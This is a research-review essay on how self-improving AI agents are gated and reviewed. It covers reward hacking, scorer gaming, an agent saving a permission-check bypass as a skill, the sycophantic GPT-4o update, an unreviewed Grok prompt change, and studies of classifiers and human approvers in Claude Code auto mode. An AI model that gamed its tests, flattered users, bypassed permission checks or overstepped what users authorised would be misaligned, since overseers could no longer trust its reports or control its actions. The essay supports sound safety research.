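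*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes two failures in loops where a language model graded the results. In some runs, the system found and read the answer key. Across six sets of tests, those runs all scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. In another case, the judge heavily weighted certain keywords, and the optimiser rewrote the agent's instructions so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of them, which broke no rule but added nothing to the answers.

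A person who read that boilerplate would probably reject it, and a perfect score should make anyone suspicious. But some harmful changes look ordinary. Shao and colleagues had a program called AFlow redesign a coding agent's workflow to solve more programming problems. The winning design generated three solutions independently and combined them. A reviewer who saw only a diagram of this workflow would have had little reason to object. Yet the agent refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code before the redesign and only 5.6% afterwards. The combining step sometimes favored the most detailed solution, which for a malicious request can be the most dangerous one.

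Repeated optimisation doesn't always have this effect. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), reward hacking became less common along a line of agents that improved through successive rewrites of the software around the model. The researchers measured this on 38 test cases involving programs for graphics chips, a kind of task not used to select the agents. They had deliberately separated the signal that the agents optimised during their work from the grade that decided which agents to keep. They couldn't identify which rewrites caused the decline, but the result is some evidence that a well-designed automated gate can avoid the problem.

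### Failures that outlast later improvements

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that use the same trick to get around a permission check. One finishes its task and saves nothing. The other saves the trick as a skill, earns a high score and reuses the skill. A model trained on that agent's work may learn the same shortcut.

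Further rounds of improvement can introduce such mistakes rather than remove them. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with correct programs that decide whether an action is allowed, and had language models repeatedly edit them to make them more efficient. One edited program checked a permission once, stored the answer and checked again only when the user's access token changed. It passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone could revoke a permission further up the chain without changing the token. The original program was still correct because it checked every time, but the optimised one kept allowing actions based on revoked permissions.

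Each of the 48 histories of this kind that were studied had an archive of past versions with their scores, and the system ran the version with the best score. In 22 histories, it kept running an unsafe program through round 100, even though the archive contained a correct one, because the scores dated from before the rule change and still ranked the unsafe program first. GPT-5.6 Sol did the editing in all 22, and none involved Claude Sonnet 4.5.

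Updating the scores fixed most of this. After 60 rounds, the results for the 48 histories were:

| Scores used to choose the program | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed scores | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

To count as "fully correct", a program must also carry out allowed actions, so it can't pass by refusing everything. The independent tests combined events in new ways and exposed a few errors that the original tests missed.

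The unsafe programs had passed all the tests that applied when the system accepted them. A human's approval would have become outdated in the same way, so approving a change once is not enough if the conditions around it can change.

Rejecting changes can also preserve a failure, since keeping the agent as it was is safe only if it was already safe. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose repairs for the same 42 failed programs. In 14 of the 84 attempts, the tests rejected every proposal, and the failed program stayed in use. Restoring the original program whenever nothing passed made all 14 safe.

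Which version the models tried to repair also mattered. In a test with three other models, six rounds of editing the failed programs left 14 of the 42 unsafe, while editing the original program left only one unsafe.

In another experiment, with 288 matched comparisons, Zhang and colleagues either tested every version in full or went back to an earlier version that passed the current tests. With either safeguard, the final programs were fully correct and cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting testing. However, these were controlled tasks with a correct original to return to and tests that the researchers could trust, and a refund agent may have neither. Safeguards can also reject good changes. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), they cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%.

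Harmless experience can also weaken a model's safety training. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent complete three rounds of ordinary software repairs and condense what it learned into strategies. With those strategies in its prompt, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents whose memories came only from harmless tasks. Harmful requests succeeded more often early on, and none of the models returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. A reviewer who read these memories one by one might find nothing wrong, so the team also has to rerun its safety tests on the whole agent.

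### The update that OpenAI approved

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

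In the update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had also reviewed the update. It ran automated tests and safety checks, had experts talk to the model and tried it on a small number of users. The tests mostly looked good, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the experts felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, which no test in the release process measured. OpenAI released the update despite the experts' unease because the numbers were favourable. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began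 a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the experts. OpenAI now says launching was the wrong call. But it doesn't say how often its experts have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they have doubts about half of all updates, blocking all of those would stop many good ones.

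The evidence from the user trial had a more basic flaw, because it included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had partly trained the model to earn. If that training had made the model too agreeable, that was likely to show up as a success in the trial results. Another approval based on the same numbers would probably not have changed the outcome, but a test for sycophancy might have. OpenAI promised to add one, and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the user metrics look good.

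### The review that xAI did not enforce

Early on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up claims about "white genocide" in South Africa on X. It did so even when users had asked about something else, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at around 3:15 a.m. Pacific time had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change violated the company's policies and circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change.

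A reviewer who applied those policies would presumably have rejected the change, but xAI already had a review process. It lacked a system to block unreviewed prompts from running. The company promised additional checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and it began publishing Grok's prompts so that the public could comment on them. Publication can help outsiders spot a bad change, but it doesn't prevent one. In July, after further incidents, the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, asked the company which checks it had put in place.

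OpenAI needed better evidence, and xAI needed a gate that its own staff couldn't bypass, so neither incident is much of an argument for approval as such. Grok's case involved an employee's change, not self-improvement, but an agent that can edit its own instructions is in much the same position as that employee. Telling the agent to ask first is a weak safeguard because compaction can delete the instruction, as it did while an agent was working on Yue's inbox. A technical barrier, like the one in Google's Auto Memory, is stronger.

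## What automated checks can decide

A technical barrier can stop an unapproved change from taking effect, but something still has to decide which changes may pass. An automated gate can decide without making anyone wait for a reviewer. Such gates can also screen single actions, as the command classifier in Claude Code does, but the gates discussed below decide which changes an agent keeps. Their decisions depend on which old cases they replay, which measures they compare and how much evidence they require. A theorem shows that no automated gate can judge every possible change correctly, though ordinary gates have problems well before they reach that limit.

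### The self-healing harness step by step

A harness is the scaffold around a model. The self-healing harness of Tayebati and colleagues leaves the model unchanged and lets the agent add rules to its own instructions in four stages: Detect, Notice, Heal and Validate.

In Detect, a program scores each turn for coherence and progress on the task. It looks for a stall, meaning ten scores in a row without a gain of 0.02 while the best score is still below 0.5, or a drop of more than 0.15 from the best score so far. A low score alone means little, because the agent may be only halfway through a long job. If the program finds a stall or a drop, it checks whether the agent called the right tools with the right arguments. If the agent didn't, the program saves the session as a failure case it can replay later.

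In Notice, the program posts its finding in a workspace outside the conversation, and the agent has to fetch it. In Heal, the agent reads the finding and the trace, then writes a plain-language rule that takes effect provisionally.

In Validate, the harness replays up to three sessions that failed in the same way and up to two protected cases, which are sessions in which the agent did well on some measures. To pass, a rule must raise the measure it is supposed to repair by at least 0.05 on at least one failure case. It fails if any measure drops by 0.05 or more on any replayed case, even if other cases improve.

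Suppose the refund agent proposes its broad rule of refunding in full whenever a customer mentions damage. On the cracked item, the agent's score for a correct outcome rises from 0.2 to 0.9, so the rule meets the first condition. In one protected case, a customer with a slightly dented box wants to swap a blue kettle for a red one. The agent used to arrange the exchange, but now it refunds the kettle and its score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, so the harness rejects the rule. A narrower rule that applies only when the product itself is damaged would probably pass.

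That result depends on the kettle being among the cases replayed. The harness does not choose protected cases for their relevance to the new rule. If it picked two at random from 40, and only two of the 40 involved this kind of harmless damage, it would miss both of those about 90% of the time, and the broad rule would pass.

When the harness cannot replay old sessions, it runs a forward trial instead, leaving the rule in force for three more sessions and keeping it if the failure stops or becomes sufficiently rare. This test is much weaker than replay. If cracked items account for one request in a hundred, a rule that did nothing would pass about 97% of the time because no cracked item came up. The forward trial also has no protected cases, so it cannot detect what the rule has broken. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was impossible, the harness rejected no rules.

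### What the gate caught

Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without the harness, using four models on four sets of tasks. The tasks involved operating apps, working at a command line, and serving airline and retail customers. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the harness kept 1,244 of them.

Replay accepted 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 failed to improve the case that had prompted them. The other 211, or 55%, caused the collateral regressions mentioned earlier, one of which lowered a task-completion score by 0.60. A gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted all 211.

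The true number of harmful proposals could be higher or lower. The harness checked at most two protected cases per round, so it must have missed some damage. But agents also behave differently from run to run, and nobody measured how often a second replay would have given the same result, so some of the 211 may have looked harmful only by chance. Even so, the figure is good evidence that a change can fix a failure without improving the agent.

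The evidence that the harness improves agents overall is weaker. The average completion score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs of runs, by between 0.004 and 0.146, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only two. On AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. On the retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.669 to 0.701. The pairs share tasks and a random seed, so they are weaker evidence than 16 independent results would be. If they were independent and the harness had no effect, the chance that all 16 would favor it would be one in 65,536.

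The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the gate. The agents without the harness had no notices and wrote no rules, so the notices, the rules or the gate could explain the gain. Tayebati and colleagues describe an experiment that would settle this, in which the same harness accepts every rule immediately, but they did not run it.

The harness cost 1.72 times as much to run as the plain agent and took between 1.7 and 7 times as long. The models that judged the agent's work also needed correcting during development, because they often marked it down for consulting the harness's own read-only tools. In one sample, 14% of their explanations cited the use of those tools as a fault, and 31 scores were wrongly zero. Clearer instructions cut the share to 0.17% and the wrong zeros to one.

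### Changes that pass alone and fail together

Testing each rule separately does not guarantee that the collection works. When GPT-5.6 Luna worked through AppWorld, the harness gave it an advantage of 0.017 over the plain agent in the first quarter of the tasks. By the last quarter, it trailed by 0.016, while the average number of active rules, all of which had passed the gate, had grown from 13 to 70. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have conflicted or crowded the model's context, but they could not tell which. However, performance relative to the plain agent improved over time in three of the five configurations with suitable data.

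To guard against this, the harness replays all its saved cases with the full set of rules and checks for a drop of at least 0.05 on a single case. Luna's decline was smaller and spread across many tasks, including some the harness had never saved.

Combinations of updates can be unsafe as well as unhelpful. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an authorised group use any listed bank account. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds an account to the list. Each is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to that account.

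To find real cases, the researchers let an agent built on Qwen3-32B develop its memory, instructions, skills and tools by established methods, with no attacker involved. They then looked at pairs of updates that were each safe and useful alone. On a set of banking tasks, 22 of 157 pairs were unsafe together. On a much broader set of tasks, 19 of 1,243 were, and a third set brought the total to 43. They also found 18 groups of three updates that were unsafe together even though every update and every pair in the group was safe.

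A gate could in principle test every combination, but the number grows quickly. With *n* entries each in memory, instructions and tools, there are 3*n*² + *n*³ ways to combine entries from different parts. For 20 entries each, there are 9,200 combinations, and adding one more entry creates another 440. Zhang and colleagues therefore moved part of the decision from the time of approval to the time of use, checking a combination only when the agent is about to act on it. Their monitor checked 20% to 34% of actions and brought the failure rate on each benchmark down to 1.27% or less.

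### Weighing gains against losses

The harness rejects a rule for any measurable loss, however large the gain elsewhere. That is sensible if the loss is a leaked address, but perhaps too strict if the agent has become slightly worse at answering questions about opening hours. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out when a change is worth making despite some losses:

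net gain ≥ *L* − (1 − *Z*)*δ*

*Z* is the share of tasks that the current agent fails. *L* is the improvement on those tasks, averaged over all tasks, and *δ* is the largest average change in results that the gate allows on the tasks that already succeed. If *L* is greater than (1 − *Z*)*δ*, the modification helps overall even if results on the successful tasks only get worse.

Suppose the refund agent fails 10% of requests and a new rule fixes half of those failures, so *L* is 0.05. The other 90% of requests already go well. The rule is worthwhile only if it breaks fewer than one in 18 of those, because 0.9 × 1/18 is also 0.05. A team that looked only at the original failures would see that half were fixed but miss the requests that the rule broke.

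The formula treats all losses as exchangeable, which they often aren't. A team could use it for ordinary quality and keep an absolute veto for matters such as privacy. Cai and colleagues also show that such a gate has a ceiling, because as an agent approaches a perfect score, the remaining improvements become too small to distinguish from measurement error and the losses the gate allows for. More testing raises the ceiling, but the effort required keeps growing.

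### How luck gets through a gate

Many self-improving systems use a simpler rule and keep any change that raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) points out that this amounts to running hundreds of statistical tests on the same few problems and accepting every positive result. In an experiment with small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, the agent's instructions contained one harmful line, and removing it could improve the score a lot. The simple rule usually found that improvement, but 30% to 42% of the changes it accepted did not help. When no real improvement was available and the agent's answers varied from run to run, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were worthless or harmful.

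PACE replaces the simple rule with an anytime-valid test, whose error rate holds however often someone checks the results and whenever they stop. The old and new agents attempt the same problems. The test starts with a stake of 1, and half of the current stake is bet on the new agent for each problem that only one agent solves. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 if the new agent solved it and by 0.5 if the old one did.

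If the new agent is no better, wins are at most as likely as losses, so the stake doesn't grow on average, since (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. Ville's inequality shows that the chance of such a stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. The gate accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins if there are no losses and more if there are. In ZayxShawn's experiment with the harmful line, this test accepted only the line's removal. When the line did less damage, the test produced a gain of 14 points, compared with 18 for the simple rule.

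The 5% applies to each change separately. An agent that proposed 100 worthless changes could still expect to get as many as five of them accepted. To cover an unlimited series of changes, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, divide one fixed error budget among all the tests. One of their schedules gives test number *k* a share of *δ*/[*k*(*k* + 1)], where *δ* is the whole budget. With a budget of 5% and the same bets as before, the gate works like this:

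| Test number | Error allowed on this test | Budget spent so far | Stake needed | Wins in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% | 120 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 3.75% | 240 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.95% | 202,000 | 31 |

The chances of a false acceptance allowed across the first *k* tests add up to 5% × *k*/(*k* + 1), which is always less than 5%. So the chance that the gate ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement stays below 5%, even if the agent keeps proposing changes forever. This guarantee depends on drawing new test cases after each change is final, on counting the failed tests too, and on a score that measures the right thing.

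Wu and colleagues tried the first two rows of this schedule on an image classifier. The first change gained 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 fresh draws, and the gate accepted it. The second had scored 0.4 points higher during development, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405 on the fresh draws, so the gate rejected it.

The budget also makes it harder for good changes to pass. In one calculation, a change with a modest real benefit had a 28.7% chance of acceptance at the ordinary 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance by the tenth test under the budget. In simulations, the budget reduced mistakes compared with testing each change at 5%, but almost all the mistakes it prevented were accepting changes with no effect, and the final agents were slightly worse because the gate had rejected useful changes. Perhaps the gate should still reject rules that do nothing, since Luna's decline suggests that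 a large collection of rules can itself do harm. But a team that cares mainly about serious damage may benefit more from better test cases than from a stricter budget.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adapts this kind of gate to an agent that fixes software. One formula for dividing the budget allocated 1.69 times the total, so Sengupta rescaled it. The resulting gate can reject changes indefinitely, and Sengupta left it out of the live coding runs because it took too long. A busy service could gather evidence faster by testing on live traffic, but a refund agent that handles only a few cracked items a week could take months to collect enough wins.

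The problem predates language models. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated a series of software updates under different approval rules. Rules that did not control the overall error rate regularly led to a gradual decline in performance that statisticians call "bio-creep".

### Holding large gains for a person

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can propose edits to its prompts, tools, skills and stored advice. A gate accepts an edit only if scores fall by no more than 0.03 on both the familiar tasks and a held-out set, and the new version costs at most 1.5 times as much to run. If the gain exceeds 0.3, the gate holds the edit for human review.

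A very large gain is often a sign that something is wrong with the test. A hold like this could have caught some of the runs described earlier that scored 100% because the system had found the answer key. It would have missed others, because the score without the answer key on one of those sets of tasks was already 88.9%, so reaching 100% was a gain of only 11.1 percentage points. It would also miss a bad change with a small, plausible gain. Most of the 211 changes that Tayebati and colleagues' harness rejected might have shown such gains under a less careful gate.

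There is little evidence yet on how the hold works in practice. The gate has evaluated only one edit that the agent derived from its own experience. The edit consisted of four pieces of advice, such as not repeating searches already recorded in earlier notes. It raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the held-out score at 1.000, but the gate rejected it because it doubled the cost. Ganesan thinks a person should decide whether that trade was worthwhile, and notes that the gain was within the noise.

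The Infinity Machine also has a mode in which agents choose a mathematical problem and write the program that scores solutions to it. Before the search starts, the system tests that program on known cases, and another agent tries to trick it. In one of three runs, the program gave worse solutions higher scores, and none of the checks detected the error. They tested whether the program accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked them correctly. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on a chip-design task, but spotted it and cancelled the job before any agent started work.

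### A limit on every automated gate

Better tests would fix many of these problems, which raises the question of whether a good enough gate could be right every time. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that it could not. They treat an agent as a computer program and use these definitions:

- *J*(*p*) is the true quality of program *p*. In the simplest version, *J*(*p*) is 1 if *p*, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it is 0.
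- Replacing *p* with *q* is an improvement if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*).
- A gate *V* is a program that looks at *p* and *q*, always finishes, and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject.
- The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

The theorem is that no gate can be both sound and complete. Suppose there were such a gate, and let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so that *J*(*p*) = 0. Let *q* be a program that runs the gate on the proposal to replace *p* with *q*, then makes the verdict wrong by outputting 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. Kleene's recursion theorem, a classical result about computation, guarantees that a program can refer to itself in this way.

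If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is not sound. If it rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no program can decide every case of any non-trivial question about what programs do. They extend the result to randomized gates that make few errors, and to gates that need only find one improvement in a list of proposals. A gate can easily meet either half of the requirement alone, since rejecting everything makes it sound and accepting everything makes it complete. The Gödel Machine's gate, which demands a mathematical proof, is sound but must miss infinitely many real improvements.

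The theorem does not apply to real gates, because they have time limits. If a gate scores only what a program does within *T* steps and considers a fixed number of proposals, it can run them all and always get that limited score right. The trick with *q* no longer works, because *q* would have to run the whole gate within *T* steps, and the gate takes longer than that.

But being right about the limited score is not the same as being right about the agent. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the limited score rises every time while the true quality falls. Here is their construction for six tasks:

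| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Score with time limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow task and breaks another. The gate counts the faster task as a gain but records no loss for the broken one, because it had already scored that task as a failure for being slow. No deception is involved, and each decision is correct by the gate's own measure. With 200 tasks, the same pattern would raise the limited score from 0 to 100 and lower the true score from 200 to 100.

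Unlike the theorem, this series of updates needs no self-referring program, only a test with a time limit.

The refund rule Floyd imagines fails in much the same way, because the test measures same-day satisfaction and the chargebacks arrive weeks later. Moser and colleagues recommend running a short test for each update and a longer one from time to time. It is an open question how much damage an agent could do between the long tests if it adapted to their schedule.

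### Whether a human reviewer escapes the limit

Moser and colleagues note that their theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a computable procedure in their sense. This doesn't show that a human reviewer can do what an automated gate can't. They prove nothing about people, so what follows is inference.

The proof assumes that the gate always answers and that a program could compute its answers. A reviewer who must decide by a deadline, using a fixed checklist, comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. If a program could simulate this reviewer perfectly, the proof would apply to them too. No agent can do that today, but an agent could learn from past approvals what a reviewer tends to like. Moser and colleagues similarly argue that keeping an automated gate's code secret makes the bad proposal harder to find but doesn't eliminate it.

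The falling true score is a more practical worry. A reviewer who saw only the limited scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would probably approve all three updates unless they asked why some tasks had stopped working. So a person helps by adding information the test lacks, such as a customer complaint. A longer test may do just as well if it can supply the same information.

### Why the proposer must not control the test

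The program *q* defeats the gate by computing the gate's decision in advance, but an agent that can edit the gate can defeat it much more easily.

Even agents that can read but not change the scoring rules often find ways around them. Ganesan counted four such incidents, usually within a single round of search. In one, the task was to build the smallest possible neural network that adds ten-digit numbers. An agent got the count down to "one parameter" in two and a half minutes by moving four of the network's numbers into the program's text, where the scorer didn't count them. Ganesan found that hidden test data and deliberate attempts to break the scorer worked better than improving the instructions. In two of the four incidents, the agents had disclosed the loophole in their reports, so reading those reports is an easy additional check.

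Designers of these systems mostly keep the test out of the agent's reach. Tayebati and colleagues' harness protects the gate, its test cases and the record of accepted rules. Wu and colleagues also protect the record of the error budget, because an agent that could reset the test count to 1 would get the easiest threshold every time. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) keeps every safeguard outside the code the agent can rewrite, but still recommends that someone review the rewritten code before use.

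The agent can still help write tests, as long as it doesn't decide which ones count. In Sengupta's system, a model reads a bug report and writes small programs that should fail until someone fixes the bug. The system keeps only those that do fail on the unrepaired code. The agent uses them to guide its work, while a separate set of hidden tests measures the result. Similarly, the refund agent could suggest difficult claims to test but not remove the dented kettle box from the tests.

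Tests sometimes need to change, for example when the refund policy changes. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) allows edits to its local scorer only when that scorer's results differ from the real-world scorer's, and it treats scorer edits differently from edits to the agent's guidance. Without such an outside reference, a scorer can drift. Gong and colleagues warn that a system may reinforce its scorer's blind spots if it revises the scorer using outputs the scorer itself selected.

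In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) has developers write the tests for a new capability before they build it. The agent can propose changes to its own policy, but only in a format that cannot refer to the tests or the gate. A separate program determines whether a change makes the policy stricter or looser, without relying on the agent's description. Stricter changes that pass the tests can take effect automatically, but looser ones always need a person's approval. In a demonstration, the agent lowered the risk score at which it notifies someone from 0.80 to 0.59, and the change took effect without review. Soni acknowledges that the results are self-graded.

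The refund agent would need a person's approval to start paying small claims without review, but not to start asking every customer for a photo. Stricter rules can also do harm. If the agent added a requirement each month, every change could pass automatically while customers with broken goods found it harder and harder to get refunds.

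## What human reviewers catch and miss

Several automated gates send their hardest decisions to a person. Soni's gate sends every loosening of a policy to a reviewer, and Ganesan's sends suspiciously large gains. Both rely on the reviewer to notice what the program couldn't. The catch rate is the share of harmful changes or actions that a reviewer blocks. Some of the evidence on catch rates is decades older than AI agents.

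### One dangerous command per session

The largest test comes from Anthropic, which in August 2026 was about to make auto mode the default in Claude Code for most of its plans. In auto mode, a model called a classifier decides whether to allow or block actions that users would otherwise be prompted to approve. Anthropic wanted to know whether this was at least as safe as an average user clicking through the prompts.

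For a coding study, 1,053 professional testers were hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

They blocked the command 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic's figures also show how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

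| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to the classifier helped very little here, although one argument for combining them is that people and programs make different mistakes. If either could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), hardly more than the classifier stopped alone. People caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed were probably harder for people too.

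Developers at work may catch more dangerous commands than the testers did. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and was about to make a change that the result supports. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. The decline over a session may also overstate the effect of fatigue, because people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth. However, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch only 41%.

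### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier figure of 93% and uses the term "approval fatigue" to describe how reviewers pay less attention as requests pile up. Some users respond by switching approval off.

Approval fatigue is surely real, but the 97% approval rate is weak evidence for it. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9%. A user who approves 97% might be catching every dangerous command and also rejecting some harmless ones, or might be rejecting 3% at random and so catching only 3% of the dangerous ones. Only a test with known dangerous commands, like the one with the 1,053 testers, can distinguish these cases.

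Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that people read plans, but it doesn't measure how many unsafe plans they catch, because someone may reject a safe plan they don't like. A plan lets the user decide on many steps at once, usually before the work begins, and the user can compare it with what they wanted done, which they know well.

Reviewing a persistent update is more like reviewing a plan than a command, so 13.6% is probably too pessimistic for updates whose faults a careful reader can see.

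Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

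Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so these percentages don't give the rates for all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making auto mode look slightly worse. People who choose manual approval may also be doing riskier work. The comparison is compatible with Anthropic's conclusion, but the controlled test is much better evidence for it.

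### The classifier's own mistakes

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project it is working on without a check. Most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway the decision. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass rechecks those actions.

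In Anthropic's earlier tests, with the classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, this system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions that Anthropic treated as harmless. But it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't given permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch.

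Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, to attack the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were artificial, and Anthropic had used some of them to guide its repairs.

The planted commands in the 1,053-tester study were clearly dangerous, and ambiguous ones are harder. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent stress test on ambiguous requests in which the classifier missed a far larger share. Willison agrees that the classifier is better than asking people to approve every action, but points to the 11% it missed and wants more independent confirmation. He imagines a software package with instructions for the agent to download some files before running the tests, using a program that actually steals data. He doubts that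 any version of auto mode could stop this.

Auto mode's classifier does better than the way people usually review, but Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Why warnings about the machine are not enough

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid even when other available information contradicts it. Psychologists studied it in aviation long before coding agents existed. It leads people to overlook a problem because the aid didn't flag it, or to follow the aid's advice when they could have seen that it was wrong.

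In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They steered with a joystick, watched a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever certain events occurred. Half had an aid that announced the events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right.

The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without one missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed the recommendation an average of 3.92 times. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82% when it was 94%.

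The aid still helped overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But a person at an approval gate is there mainly for the cases the automated checks get wrong, and those are the cases where the aid did harm. A reviewer who sees that a refund rule passed all its tests is in much the same position as a student whose aid is silent.

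Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

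Explanations may not help reviewers much. *From model failure to system harm* reports on a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. This matters for persistent updates because the agent that proposes a rule usually explains it too. By contrast, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings make people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. But most of the students in Skitka's study followed bad advice even though they had been warned.

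### When attention drifts

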